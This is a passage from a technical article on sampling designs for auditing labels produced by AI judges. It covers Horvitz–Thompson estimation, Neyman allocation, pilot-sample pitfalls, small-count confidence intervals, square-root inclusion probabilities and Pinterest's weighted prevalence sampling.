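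The circus statistician objects that this plan cannot give an unbiased estimate. The owner and the statistician compromise on a random draw that gives Sambo a 99/100 chance of selection and each of the other elephants a 1/4,900 chance. When the draw picks Sambo, the owner is ready to multiply Sambo's weight by 50, but the statistician insists on the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, which is Sambo's weight times 100/99, and loses the job. Had the draw picked Jumbo, the largest elephant, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

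Suppose every elephant weighs 4 tonnes, so the true total is 200 tonnes. The estimate is 4.04 tonnes with probability 0.99 and 19,600 tonnes with probability 0.01. The average is 0.99 × 4.04 + 0.01 × 19,600 = 200, so the estimator is unbiased. But as Alan Welsh's commentary *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011) observes, the estimate is far from the true total in every possible sample.

*Selected Works of Debabrata Basu* (DasGupta, 2011) reprints the whole essay, in which Basu proposes a test he called face validity. The surveyor subtracts the observed total from the estimate and checks whether the remainder is a believable figure for everything unobserved. If Sambo is drawn, the remainder is 1/99 of Sambo's weight, so the estimate implies that the other 49 elephants weigh 40 kilograms in total. Basu also thought it perverse that the units a surveyor least wants to select receive the largest weights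 if they are selected.

An unbiased audit can still produce odd estimates. Suppose a project audits each of 80,000 high-confidence labels with probability 0.001, so each error found adds 1,000 to the estimated total. If the group contains 800 errors, the expert will find none of them with probability 45%, one with probability 36%, and two with probability 14%, so the estimate will usually be 0, 1,000 or 2,000. It averages 800 over repeated audits, but the closest any single audit can get is 1,000.

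### Replies to Basu

Several statisticians answered Basu in the discussion that DasGupta reprints with the essay. J. C. Koop blamed the choice of probabilities. If the statistician had made them proportional to the elephants' recorded weights, and all the elephants had grown by the same percentage, the estimate would have been exactly right whichever elephant was picked. V. P. Godambe similarly argued that inclusion probabilities should reflect what the surveyor already knows. The circus plan gave 49 elephants of very different sizes the same tiny probability, and gave Sambo one nearly 5,000 times larger because he was average.

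Basu replied that Koop's plan worked only because Koop trusted the ratios between present and past weights. Someone who trusts those ratios can use them with any elephant, and the random draw adds only the appearance of objectivity. Basu asked what Koop would do on learning that Jumbo had been on hunger strike for ten days. Basu also noted that a survey has one set of selection probabilities but usually many totals to estimate, and the probabilities can't suit them all.

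The weights in the table give an unbiased estimate of the errors in any part of the dataset, such as all the articles about sport, because the proof still holds when e counts only the errors in that part. But audit probabilities chosen to estimate the overall error rate may be poor for estimating the errors in sport articles. Basu called the estimate "utterly ridiculous" in the extreme case of a part containing a single label, where it is either 0 or 1/π.

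Hájek proposed dividing the weighted total of the sampled elephants' present weights by the weighted total of their past weights, then multiplying by the known past weight of the whole herd. With one elephant in the sample, the selection probability cancels. The estimate is then 50 times Sambo's present weight if Sambo is selected, as the owner wanted, or the herd's past weight scaled by Jumbo's growth if Jumbo is selected. Hájek accepted the small bias, and considered unbiasedness useful only because heavily biased estimates are poor whatever their other merits. The Hájek estimator used for audits is the same formula with every past weight set to 1. Basu saw no particular merit in Hájek's proposal, since a surveyor who trusts the growth ratios could use the ordinary ratio estimate without any sampling weights.

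G. A. Barnard defended the standard methods for surveys in which little is known about individual units. Label audits are closer to that case than the elephant example is, because the owner had a recent weight for every elephant and good reason to trust it, while an auditor's confidence scores may be badly calibrated. Basu conceded that a random sample can guard against unknown biases. For instance, an owner who had to let the trainer choose three elephants would be wise to insist on a random choice, because the trainer might think of sick animals first.

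Brewer, writing four decades later, made the choice depend on sample size. A prediction model is better when the sample is small and the model is accurate. But unless the model holds exactly, there is some sample size beyond which the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is more efficient. Brewer recommended combining them, and one of the estimators that Zhao reviews does so. It starts from a guess mᵢ for each label, such as the error rate expected in its group, and uses the audit only to correct the guesses:

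T̂ = Σ mᵢ + Σ Sᵢ(eᵢ − mᵢ)/πᵢ.

If the guesses are fixed before the audit, the estimate is unbiased however bad they are, by the same proof as before. Using guesses reduces the standard error only modestly when errors are rare and every item in a group has the same guess. In the running example with independent sampling, even guessing each group's true error rate would reduce the standard error only from 437 errors to 425.

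Much of the disagreement disappears when an audit draws a fixed number of labels from each group. Someone who rejects weighting but believes that the unchecked labels in a group resemble the checked ones would multiply each group's observed error rate by its size. For the high-confidence group, this gives 6/589 × 80,000 = 815, the same as the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. The estimate also passes Basu's test, because it applies the checked labels' error rate to the unchecked ones.

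The example with probability 0.001 amounts to about 80 checks on a group with an error rate of 1%. One error in 80 checks would suggest 1,000 errors in the group with or without Horvitz–Thompson weights, so the problem in that example is that 80 checks are too few. Basu's objection is stronger when each label has its own inclusion probability, because two very similar labels can then have very different weights. If one had probability 0.5 and the other 0.001, finding the first wrong would add 2 errors to the estimate, and finding the second wrong would add 1,000.

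## Dividing the audit among strata by Neyman allocation

Neyman allocation, which produced the 589, 263 and 148 checks in the running example, uses each stratum's size and the standard deviation of its errors. The project knows the sizes before the audit starts but has to guess or estimate the standard deviations, which causes most of the practical difficulties.

### The stratified estimate and its variance

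Suppose stratum h holds N_h of the N accepted labels, so that its share is W_h = N_h/N. The expert checks a simple random sample of n_h labels from it and finds that a share p̂_h are wrong. The stratified estimate of the error rate is

R̂ = Σ W_h p̂_h.

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimate again, with weight N_h/n_h for each checked label. Draws in different strata are independent, so their variances add up:

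Var(R̂) = Σ W_h² (1 − n_h/N_h) S_h²/n_h.

Here S_h is the standard deviation of e (1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one) within the stratum. If the stratum's true error rate is p_h, then S_h² is p_h(1 − p_h), apart from a factor of N_h/(N_h − 1) that is negligible in groups of thousands. The term 1 − n_h/N_h is the finite-population correction, which reaches zero when the expert has checked the whole stratum. In the running example it lowers the standard error only from 0.428 to 0.425 percentage points, so the figures below omit it.

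Cochran (1977) points out in *Sampling Techniques* that this variance depends only on variation within the strata. If the labels in a stratum were all right or all wrong, a single check would be enough to determine that stratum's error rate.

### The best split of a fixed number of checks

The problem is to choose the n_h that minimise Σ W_h²S_h²/n_h while adding up to n. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint, the function to minimise is

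Σ W_h²S_h²/n_h + λ(Σ n_h − n).

Setting the derivative with respect to each n_h to zero gives W_h²S_h²/n_h² = λ, so n_h must be proportional to W_hS_h. Making the counts add up to n then gives Neyman allocation:

n_h = n × W_hS_h / Σ W_jS_j, with variance (Σ W_jS_j)²/n.

In the condition W_h²S_h²/n_h² = λ, the left side is roughly the reduction in variance from one more check in stratum h. At the optimum, this reduction is the same in every stratum. Under proportional allocation, one more low-confidence check would reduce the variance about 16 times as much as one more high-confidence check, so moving some checks from high-confidence to low-confidence labels would lower it.

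In the running example, the three standard deviations are 0.099, 0.237 and 0.4. Multiplying them by the shares 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 gives 0.0796, 0.0356 and 0.0200. Splitting 1,000 checks in proportion to these products gives 588.7, 263.4 and 147.9.

| Allocation | High | Medium | Low | Standard error (points) | Simple random checks for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random (expected counts) | 800 | 150 | 50 | 0.513 | 1,000 |
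| Proportional | 800 | 150 | 50 | 0.494 | 1,078 |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 334 | 0.490 | 1,094 |
| Neyman | 589 | 263 | 148 | 0.428 | 1,437 |

High-confidence labels make up 80% of the set but get 59% of the checks. Their errors are rare, so correctness varies less within this group than within the other two. The group still gets most of the checks because it is so large.

The rule is named after Neyman, whose 1934 paper *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* argued for random sampling over hand-picked "representative" districts. The statistician A. L. Bowley had considered only strata sampled in proportion to their size, and Neyman dropped that restriction. Fienberg and Tanur (1995) describe an acrimonious dispute over who first found some basic results of sampling theory, but they credit Neyman's paper with a pivotal role in using the mathematics to plan real surveys.

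Neyman's own example was a survey of Polish workers, who made up, say, 60% of the population in some districts and 5% in others. He warned against leaving out the 5% districts, because they could contain as many workers in total as the 60% districts. Similarly, the high-confidence group in the running example has a low error rate but contains many errors.

Some checks may also take more time or money than others. Cochran models the total cost as a fixed overhead plus c_h for each check in stratum h. The best n_h is then proportional to W_hS_h/√c_h. Suppose a low-confidence label takes an expert four times as long to check as any other, and the budget is 1,000 units of time. The best split is about 513, 229 and 64 checks, with a standard error of 0.491 points. Keeping the original proportions, which ignore the difference in time, would give 0.514 points.

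The square root is easy to forget. The blog post *Neyman Allocation, only exact* (2020) divides by the cost itself. This overcorrects for cost and, in this example, gives a standard error of 0.514, the same as ignoring cost.

### How much comes from the strata and how much from the split

Stratifying and sampling unequally are separate steps with separate gains. The variance of a simple random audit has three parts:

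R(1 − R)/n = (1/n) Σ W_h(p_h − R)² + (1/n) Σ W_h(S_h − S̄)² + S̄²/n,

where S̄ = Σ W_hS_h is the average standard deviation. Proportional allocation removes the first term, which measures how far the strata's error rates differ. Neyman allocation also removes the second, which measures how far their standard deviations differ.

In the running example, stratifying with proportional allocation cuts the variance by 7%. Neyman allocation cuts it by a further 23% of its original value, so about three quarters of the total reduction comes from sampling the strata at different rates.

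Cochran gives an example in which both steps matter more. He estimates the total population of 64 American cities from a sample of 24, with the 16 largest cities in one stratum and the other 48 in a second. The standard error is 2,365 thousand people with simple random sampling, 1,372 thousand with proportional allocation and 1,044 thousand with 12 cities from each stratum. Neyman's formula would give sample sizes of 12.2 and 11.8, so equal allocation is almost optimal in this example, but that does not hold in general.

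Proportional allocation is also the safe choice. By the formula above, it never increases the variance, and it leaves the variance unchanged if all strata have the same error rate. This result is exact when an item can be drawn twice. Real audits never check a label twice, and *Why stratification may hurt, & how much* (Klaassen and Lenstra, 2008) shows that they can do very slightly worse with strata than without. Never repeating an item helps one large sample more than several small ones, so splitting the sample loses some of that benefit.

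For m equal strata with the same error rate, the variance under proportional allocation rises by a factor of (N − 1)/(N − m). With three strata and about 100,000 labels, the increase is 0.002%. Cochran called such cases an academic curiosity, which seems right for audits of this size.

Klaassen and Lenstra prove that if every stratum has the same error rate, any allocation other than the proportional one is worse than simple random sampling. If all three groups in the running example had an error rate of 2.7%, the Neyman counts of 589, 263 and 148 would give a standard error of 0.559 percentage points, and equal allocation would give 0.724.

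Even when error rates differ, an auditor can overcorrect for them. An auditor looking for mistakes where they are common might check 100 high-confidence labels, 400 medium ones and 500 low ones. The standard error would be 0.82 points, no better than that of a simple random audit of 390 labels. Neyman warned in 1934 that a wrong adjustment can be worse than proportional sampling and recommended proportional sampling for surveys that measure many unrelated things.

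Moderate mistakes in the allocation increase the standard error only slightly, though. Rounding the split to 500, 300 and 200 raises it from 0.428 to 0.435. Guessing that the high-confidence error rate is 0.5% instead of 1% raises it to 0.434.

Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, applied these designs to measuring the accuracy of image classifiers. They divided each test set into ten strata by predicted accuracy. The best designs were about ten times as efficient as simple random sampling on CIFAR-10 and about five times as efficient on Stanford Cars, but no more efficient on Dmlab Frames.

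When errors are rare, gains that large require a score that concentrates nearly all the errors in a small part of the set. In the running example, 30% of the judge's errors are in the largest group, so the gain is a factor of 1.44.

Fogliato and colleagues had to estimate the standard deviations from predicted accuracy, and with uncalibrated predictions Neyman allocation was sometimes worse than simple random sampling. With calibrated predictions from a stronger model, it was consistently at least as good. They recommend proportional allocation by default and Neyman allocation only if the predictions are well calibrated, since misleading confidence scores can leave too few checks for a stratum that needs more. That seems a little too cautious for a project that can estimate the standard deviations from expert checks in an earlier audit.

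### Choosing the strata

Confidence bands are the natural choice of strata because the judge has already scored every label. Fogliato and colleagues prove that if the score equals the true chance of a correct label, given everything known about the item, the best strata under proportional allocation depend only on that score. They suggest forming the strata by k-means clustering, which groups items so that the scores within each group are close together.

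Real confidence scores fall short of that ideal, so the type of task adds information. Suppose 60,000 of the 80,000 high-confidence labels come from an easy task with an error rate of 0.25%, and 20,000 come from a hard task with an error rate of 3.25%, so the group still contains 800 errors. If we split the group by task and reallocate the 1,000 checks, the easy task gets 248, the hard task 293, the medium-confidence group 294 and the low-confidence group 165. The standard error falls from 0.428 to 0.383 percentage points. This gain is the reason to stratify by task type as well as confidence, at least where a task is large and its error rates are clearly different.

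*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a rough idea of what task strata alone can save. It considers a language model that explains 80% of the variance in human ratings on one dimension of quality and 10% on another. Using a separate sampling rate for each dimension reduced the number of human reviews needed by up to 12.9%, compared with one rate for both. This saving is useful but would not justify an elaborate design.

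Some projects also want an error rate for each task. Cochran advises treating a subdivision as a separate population if its estimate needs a known precision. For a task with a 6% error rate, a standard error of two percentage points takes about 141 checks, regardless of how many Neyman's formula would assign to it. Those checks still count towards the overall estimate, weighted by the task's share of the accepted labels.

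The choice of cut on the confidence scale affects the standard error. With two strata under Neyman allocation, separating the high group from the other two gives a standard error of 0.437, while separating the low group gives 0.462. The first cut is better because it isolates the many labels with few errors. Using both cuts lowers the standard error only to 0.428.

Bands of equal width are often a poor choice. With ten such bands, most labels from a judge like gpt-6-sol, which is usually at least 90% confident, would fall in the top one.

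*The construction of stratified designs in R with the package stratification*, by Baillargeon and Rivest, describes software for several standard survey methods of placing the boundaries between strata. The cumulative root frequency method sorts items into many narrow bins, adds up the square roots of the bin counts, and divides the running total into equal parts. The geometric method keeps a constant ratio between successive boundaries. That could suit a scale of expected error rates, where the step from 0.1% to 1% may matter as much as the step from 1% to 10%. The package can also search for optimal boundaries by iteration. Whatever the method, the project team must fix the boundaries before it sees the experts' verdicts.

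In theory, adding strata keeps reducing the variance, but each stratum gets fewer checks. If a project divides 1,000 checks among ten confidence bands crossed with ten task types, each of the 100 strata gets ten checks on average. In a stratum with a 1% error rate, ten checks find no errors 90% of the time, so they provide almost no information about that stratum's standard deviation. The overall estimate remains unbiased, but the project can no longer allocate checks well or calculate a trustworthy margin of error. For 1,000 checks and errors this rare, three to ten strata are probably enough.

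### Whole numbers and minimum counts

Neyman's formula rarely gives whole numbers, and ordinary rounding may miss the best whole-number split. Tommy Wright found an exact method. *Neyman Allocation, only exact* explains that the same method is used to divide seats in the US House of Representatives among the states.

The procedure gives every stratum one check, then assigns the rest one at a time. Raising a stratum's count from n_h to n_h + 1 reduces the variance by W_h²S_h²/(n_h(n_h + 1)), and each new check goes where that reduction is largest. In the running example, the strata end up with 589, 263 and 148 checks, the same as with rounding. According to the blog post, the exact method makes no real difference.

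Assigning items to strata one at a time is more useful when the budget might change. *Optimal dynamic sample allocation among strata* gives an algorithm for doing this so that the sample is the best for its size wherever the process stops. If an expert leaves halfway through, the project loses precision, but the sample is still well divided among the strata.

Small strata need both a maximum and a minimum number of checks. Neyman allocation can assign a stratum more checks than it has labels, in which case the expert checks the whole stratum and the remaining checks are divided among the other strata by the same formula. Choi and colleagues give each non-empty confidence stratum at least one check. Cochran requires at least two, because a single observation gives no estimate of the variance, and *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) uses the same minimum. These minimums only make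 the arithmetic possible. For a stratum with a 1% error rate, a useful minimum is closer to a few hundred checks.

### The zero-error trap

Choi and colleagues include Neyman allocation in their experiments as an "oracle" because it needs the true standard deviations, which depend on the labels the audit is meant to check. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* replaces them with values computed from the judge's scores. Neyman suggested a preliminary enquiry to estimate them, and many later designs run a pilot. For example, *Position* (2025) proposes testing language models by querying the model a few times on each question, estimating how much its performance varies, and then allocating the remaining queries with Neyman's formula.

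Neyman allocation based on a pilot sample can fail badly when errors are rare. At a true error rate of 1%, a pilot of 100 labels contains no errors 37% of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the formula assigns the stratum no further checks, and the final interval is computed as if the stratum's error rate were known to be zero. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) describes the same failure in two-group experiments, where a group with no variation in the pilot gets no observations in the main study.

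Suppose the auditor in the running example starts with 100 checks in each group and finds 0, 6 and 20 errors. Of the other 700 checks, 448 go to the medium group and 252 to the low group. If the checks in those two groups keep finding errors at the true rates, the audit ends with an estimate of 1.9% and a standard error of 0.19 points. The 95% interval runs from about 1.5% to 2.3%, well below the true 2.7%. Adding checks to the second wave would narrow the interval but leave the estimate too low.

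The trap also biases the audit as a whole, because an estimate that is too high after the pilot leads to more checks, which bring it closer to the truth, while an estimate of zero is never corrected. If the pilots in the other two groups match their true error rates, the estimated rate for the high-confidence group averages about 0.7% over repeated audits instead of 1%.

A simple remedy is to add half an error and half a correct label to each group's pilot results before computing the standard deviations. The high-confidence group then has a provisional error rate of 0.5/101, or about 0.5%, and gets about half of the remaining 700 checks. Its average estimate over repeated audits rises to about 0.98%. A larger pilot also helps, since 300 checks at a 1% error rate find no errors only 5% of the time. At a 0.1% error rate, however, 300 checks find no errors 74% of the time, so setting a minimum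 number of checks for large strata is safer than relying on the pilot.

*TS-Neyman* (2026) avoids a separate pilot by updating the allocation as results come in. It uses Thompson sampling, which draws a value for each stratum's unknown standard deviation from those plausible given the data so far, then allocates checks as if the drawn values were true. The value drawn for a stratum with no errors so far can still be above zero, so that stratum keeps receiving some checks.

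Small pilots are risky even if they find an error or two. In *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, Cai and Rafi (2022) found that, in experiments comparing two groups, Neyman allocation from a small pilot gave less precise results than groups of equal size if the groups' true variances were similar or the outcomes had high kurtosis. High kurtosis means that rare extreme values account for much of the variance. Rare label errors have extremely high kurtosis. A variable that equals 1 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise has a kurtosis of 98, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

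### Intervals when errors are few

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, with

SE² = Σ W_h² p̂_h(1 − p̂_h)/(n_h − 1).

For the audit that found 6, 16 and 30 errors under Neyman allocation, the interval is 1.9% to 3.6%.

To account for uncertainty in the standard error itself, Cochran replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier from Student's t distribution, based on an effective number of degrees of freedom. For these counts his formula gives nearly 1,000, which leaves the multiplier at about 1.96. But the formula assumes normally distributed data, and Cochran notes that it overstates the degrees of freedom when kurtosis is high. Allowing for the kurtosis of 0/1 data reduces the number to about 33, which still raises the multiplier only to 2.03. The interval's symmetry is a bigger concern than its width, because with few errors the true rate can be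 much further above the estimate than below it.

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, found that in legal document searches, where relevant documents are sparse in the unread pile, normal intervals often missed the true value more frequently than their stated confidence level allows. Webber also points out that a firm evaluating its own search by the point estimate alone has a perverse incentive to use a small sample, because a small sample is less likely to turn up a missed document. Anyone auditing their own judge has the same incentive.

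Webber's alternatives start from a probability distribution for each group's true rate. One of them carries over easily to a label audit:

1. For a stratum with k errors in n_h checks, use a beta distribution with parameters k + ½ and n_h − k + ½. The added halves are known as the Jeffreys prior.
2. Draw one error rate at random from each stratum's distribution, multiply each by W_h and add them up.
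3. Repeat this many thousands of times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the totals as the interval.

Zero errors in 100 checks then gives the high-confidence group an error-rate range of up to about 2.5%, instead of a certain zero. For the audit that fell into the trap, the interval widens to roughly 1.65% to 3.9%, which includes the true 2.7%. The wider interval doesn't restore the precision lost by checking only 100 of 80,000 labels, but it reflects that loss. If the sample is a large part of a stratum, Webber's preferred version replaces the beta distribution with a beta-binomial one, which accounts for the labels already checked.

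A more conservative option is to compute an exact interval for each stratum and add the weighted limits. For 95% confidence overall with three strata, each interval needs about 98.3% confidence. The guarantee doesn't depend on a prior, but the method assumes every stratum could be at its worst at the same time. For the audit with 6, 16 and 30 errors, this roughly doubles the width of the overall interval.

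The Jeffreys prior can overstate the error rate when there are many strata, because it adds half an error to each one. The 1.5 errors it adds to three strata hardly matter in an audit of 1,000 checks. But with 100 equal strata and ten checks in each, it adds 50 errors to the 27 an expert would expect to find, and the interval centres on about 7% instead of 2.7%. An auditor who wants that many strata should merge them before computing the interval, or use a prior with a mean close to the error rate found in earlier audits.

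## Giving each item its own chance of being audited

Stratified sampling gives every label in a group the same chance of being audited, but auditors often have more information about individual labels. For example, the judge may have given one label confidence 0.91 and another 0.98, on tasks of different difficulty. Dividing the strata further to capture these differences soon leaves too few checks in each. Auditors can instead give each label its own inclusion probability and use Horvitz–Thompson weights to keep the estimate unbiased.

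### The square-root rule

Let gᵢ be the chance that label i is wrong, given everything the project knows before the audit. Under Poisson sampling, the estimated number of errors has variance Σ eᵢ(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ, the formula used earlier and in *Learning from Survey Training Samples*, a 2016 paper on classifiers' mistakes. The auditor doesn't know eᵢ, but its expected value is gᵢ, so the expected variance is

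Σ gᵢ/πᵢ − Σ gᵢ.

Only the first sum depends on the probabilities. We minimise it as we did for Neyman allocation, with the constraint that the πᵢ add up to n. A Lagrange multiplier gives gᵢ/πᵢ² = λ for every label, so πᵢ must be proportional to √gᵢ. A label four times as likely to be wrong should get twice the chance of being audited.

*Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) proves the same rule for a wider class of estimates with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which here gives

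(Σ √gᵢ)² ≤ (Σ gᵢ/πᵢ)(Σ πᵢ) = n Σ gᵢ/πᵢ.

The first sum is therefore at least (Σ √gᵢ)²/n, and it reaches that value only when πᵢ is proportional to √gᵢ. The auditor caps the probabilities at 1, as under Neyman allocation.

The table compares several rules in the running example, assuming that the auditor knows each group's true error rate. The counts are averages.

| Probability proportional to | High | Medium | Low | Standard error (points) |
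|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal for all labels) | 800 | 150 | 50 | 0.517 |
| √g | 575 | 264 | 161 | 0.437 |
| g | 296 | 333 | 370 | 0.517 |
| g² | 31 | 206 | 763 | 1.47 |
| Equal mix of the rules for 1 and g | 548 | 242 | 210 | 0.440 |

The square-root counts are close to Neyman's 589, 263 and 148. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019), which describes how YouTube estimates the share of videos that break its rules, explains the small difference. Neyman's rule uses √(g(1 − g)), which is close to √g when errors are rare but peaks at an error rate of 50%, while √g keeps rising. If every label in a group were wrong, a stratified audit would need only one check there, but the Horvitz–Thompson estimate would still vary with the number of labels drawn from the group.

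In this example, separate probabilities have no advantage over strata because every label in a group has the same error rate. They help when the rates vary within a group. If the high-confidence group consists of an easy task and a hard one, as in the earlier example, the square-root rule gives a standard error of 0.392 points, compared with 0.428 for the original three strata. Making the two tasks separate strata lowered the standard error slightly further, to 0.383. Item-level probabilities therefore help most when a project has more useful distinctions than it can turn into strata.

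### Sampling in direct proportion to the chance of error

A more obvious rule is to make a label's audit probability directly proportional to its chance of being wrong. In the table, this rule performs exactly as well as giving every label the same probability. Let G = Σ gᵢ. Under direct proportion, πᵢ = ngᵢ/G, so each term gᵢ/πᵢ equals G/n and the N terms add up to NG/n. With equal probabilities, πᵢ = n/N and the sum is again NG/n.

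Sampling in direct proportion gives a very precise estimate for the small, low-confidence group but leaves only 296 checks for the large, high-confidence group. Each error found in the high-confidence group then adds 270 to the estimated total, compared with 139 under the square-root rule, and this loss of precision cancels the gain in the low-confidence group.

Press reaches the same result for a different problem in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*. Security staff search a large population for one criminal by screening people at random, possibly the same person more than once. If person j is the criminal with probability pⱼ and each screening selects that person with probability qⱼ, the search takes Σ pⱼ/qⱼ screenings on average. This sum has the same form as the one above, so it is again smallest when qⱼ is proportional to √pⱼ. Setting qⱼ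 equal to pⱼ takes as many screenings on average as choosing everyone with equal probability, because staff keep screening the same innocent people.

Zrnic and Candès's *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) also derives the square-root rule, but its practical rule for yes/no outcomes makes the audit probability directly proportional to the model's uncertainty. It mixes these probabilities with equal ones in case the model's uncertainty is wrongly close to zero. The mixing also recovers most of the efficiency lost by not using the square-root rule. In the running example, the proportional rule and equal probabilities each give a standard error of 0.517 points, while an equal mix of the two gives 0.440. In a test on survey data about approval of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messaging after the 2020 election, the mixed rule needed about 25% fewer responses than uniform sampling for the same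 precision.

All of these rules need an estimate of gᵢ. One minus the judge's confidence could serve, but *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) found that taking a model's probabilities at face value could make the sampling overconfident. Liu recommends estimating the rate at each score from earlier reviews, for example with a regression. The square root also reduces the effect of mistakes in gᵢ, since overstating gᵢ fourfold only doubles the label's audit probability relative to the others.

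### Fixing the number of checks

Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, use conditional Poisson sampling to make the sample size fixed rather than random. The simplest version draws Poisson samples repeatedly until one contains exactly n items. Accepting only samples of that size changes the inclusion probabilities, so an algorithm first adjusts the probabilities used in the draws to make the final ones match the planned values.

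In large samples, the method's variance is never higher than with ordinary Poisson sampling. Across 14 experiments, its error was never significantly larger, and it was significantly smaller in six. The benefit was largest when the values being averaged were far from zero. With equal probabilities, fixing the size cut the error by 26% for a population with a mean of 2 but made no real difference for one with a mean of 0. Label errors are rare, so their average is close to zero, and the formula of Skalnes and Oberst lowers the standard error in the running example only from 0.437 to 0.429 points. The main benefit for a label audit is knowing exactly how much expert time it will need.

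### How Pinterest samples its content

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has used item-level probabilities every day for more than a year. It estimates what share of a day's views on Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, went to content that broke a given policy. It works as follows:

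1. Each item gets a weight w = C^ν(s^γ + ε). C is the number of times users saw the item that day, s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models, and ε is a small floor that keeps every item's chance above zero. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the weight, and both are 1 in production. An item without a score gets a substitute, such as the day's median.
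2. For each item, the computer draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and computes a key, −log(U)/w. It keeps the m items with the smallest keys.
3. A language model labels each sampled item as violating (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0), following a description of the policy that Pinterest's experts have reviewed.
4. The system estimates the share of views that went to violations as θ̂ = Σ(CY/p) / Σ(C/p), where p is the item's weight divided by the total weight of all items.
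5. It computes a residual, (CY − θ̂C)/p, for each sampled item. The standard error is the standard deviation of these residuals, divided by √m and by the average of C/p. The 95% interval is θ̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.
6. Dashboards show Kish's effective sample size, with C/p as the weights, alongside the share of violations in the sample and the width of the interval.

The method in step 2 is called weighted reservoir sampling. Items with larger weights tend to get smaller keys, and the sample consists of the m items with the smallest keys. The computer needs to store only the m smallest-key items found so far, so it can process tens of millions of items in a single pass. The largest key it keeps, τ, also gives the approximate probability of including an item of weight w, 1 − e^(−wτ).

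The formulas in steps 4 and 5 are for sampling that can pick an item more than once, but reservoir sampling never repeats an item. Dobi and colleagues also give formulas for sampling without repeats and report that both sets produce similar estimates when the population is large.

With the production settings, C cancels out of C/p, and an item's weight in the estimate is proportional to 1/(s + ε). A violation with a risk score of 0.1 therefore counts about eight times as much as one with a score of 0.8. Popular items need no extra weight because they are already more likely to enter the sample.

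The system can also use one sample for many breakdowns. To estimate prevalence in one country, for example, it replaces C in the numerator and denominator with each item's views from that country and leaves p unchanged.

The interval in step 5 can be too narrow when violations are rare. In Liu's simulation with five strata, normal intervals performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000 items. Sampling more of the risky content makes this worse because it leaves fewer checks for low-risk items, where one violation would have a large weight. YouTube instead used a stratified version of the Wilson interval, which stays reasonable at low counts. Pinterest also resamples each day's items to get a second interval, and flags days when a few heavily weighted violations dominate the estimate, but resampling can't reveal a kind of violation that the original sample missed.

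### What the weighting gained

Dobi and colleagues compared this sampling with sampling by views alone, using the same number of labels. In three policy areas, the share of violations in the sample rose by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8.

These factors overstate the gain in precision. In the paper's simulation, 0.5% of 300,000 items were violations, and the system labelled 10,000 items at a time. Raising the score exponent γ from 0 to 1 nearly quadrupled the share of violations in the sample, from 0.5% to 1.9%, and narrowed the interval by about 46%. Narrowing the interval that much by labelling more items would take about 3.4 times as many labels. Liu reports that weighted sampling at YouTube more than tripled the number of violations found and narrowed the interval by more than 30%, roughly the same narrowing as doubling the sample would give.

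An exponent of 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%, but the effective sample size fell to 8% of the actual sample size. With an exponent of 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with an exponent of 1, even though 20% of the sampled items were violations. The effective sample size fell to about 1% of the actual size, and a few items with very large weights dominated each estimate. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest exponent that yields enough violations.

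Exponents of 1 and 2 did well in the simulation, even though the square-root rule gives ½, because the simulation's risk score isn't a probability. The distributions used to generate the scores make the odds of a violation proportional to (s/(1 − s))^4.5. At low scores, the square root of the chance of a violation therefore grows roughly as s^2.25, so an exponent of 2 comes close to the square-root rule. An auditor whose score is a well-calibrated chance of error should use an exponent of about ½. Copying Pinterest's exponent of 1 in that case would lose nearly all the benefit.

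The simulation also included risk scores that had become worse at separating violations from other content. Moderate deterioration widened the interval by 27% and severe deterioration by 63%, while the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value. The effective sample size rose from 43% of the sample with the original scores to 49% with the worst ones, even though the estimate had become less precise. It depends only on the weights, not on how many violations the sample contains, so Pinterest's dashboards also show the share of violations.

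### How this differs from auditing accepted labels

Pinterest measures prevalence, the share of views that went to violating content. Facebook's version, which *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* compares to the concentration of a pollutant in the air, counts each post in proportion to its views. An audit of accepted labels usually counts every label once, which means setting C to 1 for all items. Unequal weights would make sense if some labels mattered much more than others, for example because a training program used them more often.

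Pinterest samples towards content that probably breaks a rule, while a label audit should sample towards labels that are probably wrong. Suppose a judge has labelled an obviously violent video "violating" with 99% confidence. Pinterest's weights would favour the video, but an auditor's would not, because the label is probably right. A label audit that used a risk score unchanged would devote many checks to correct labels of harmful content.

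The biggest difference is that Pinterest uses a language model to label items, so its system relies on the kind of verdict that a label audit is meant to check. Before launching each new measure, Pinterest compares the model's results with majority votes of three human reviewers, and it continues to monitor the model afterwards. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) report in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* that replacing those three-person votes with a language model made prevalence measurement more than 30 times cheaper. The model's mistakes still affect the estimate, however many items it labels.

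### Reviewer error and the Rogan–Gladen correction

Human experts make mistakes too, and the effect on the estimate is the same. Let r be the share of true violations that the reviewer catches (the sensitivity), and let f be the share of harmless items that the reviewer wrongly flags (the false positive rate). If the true rate is θ, the measured rate will average

θ_L = rθ + f(1 − θ).

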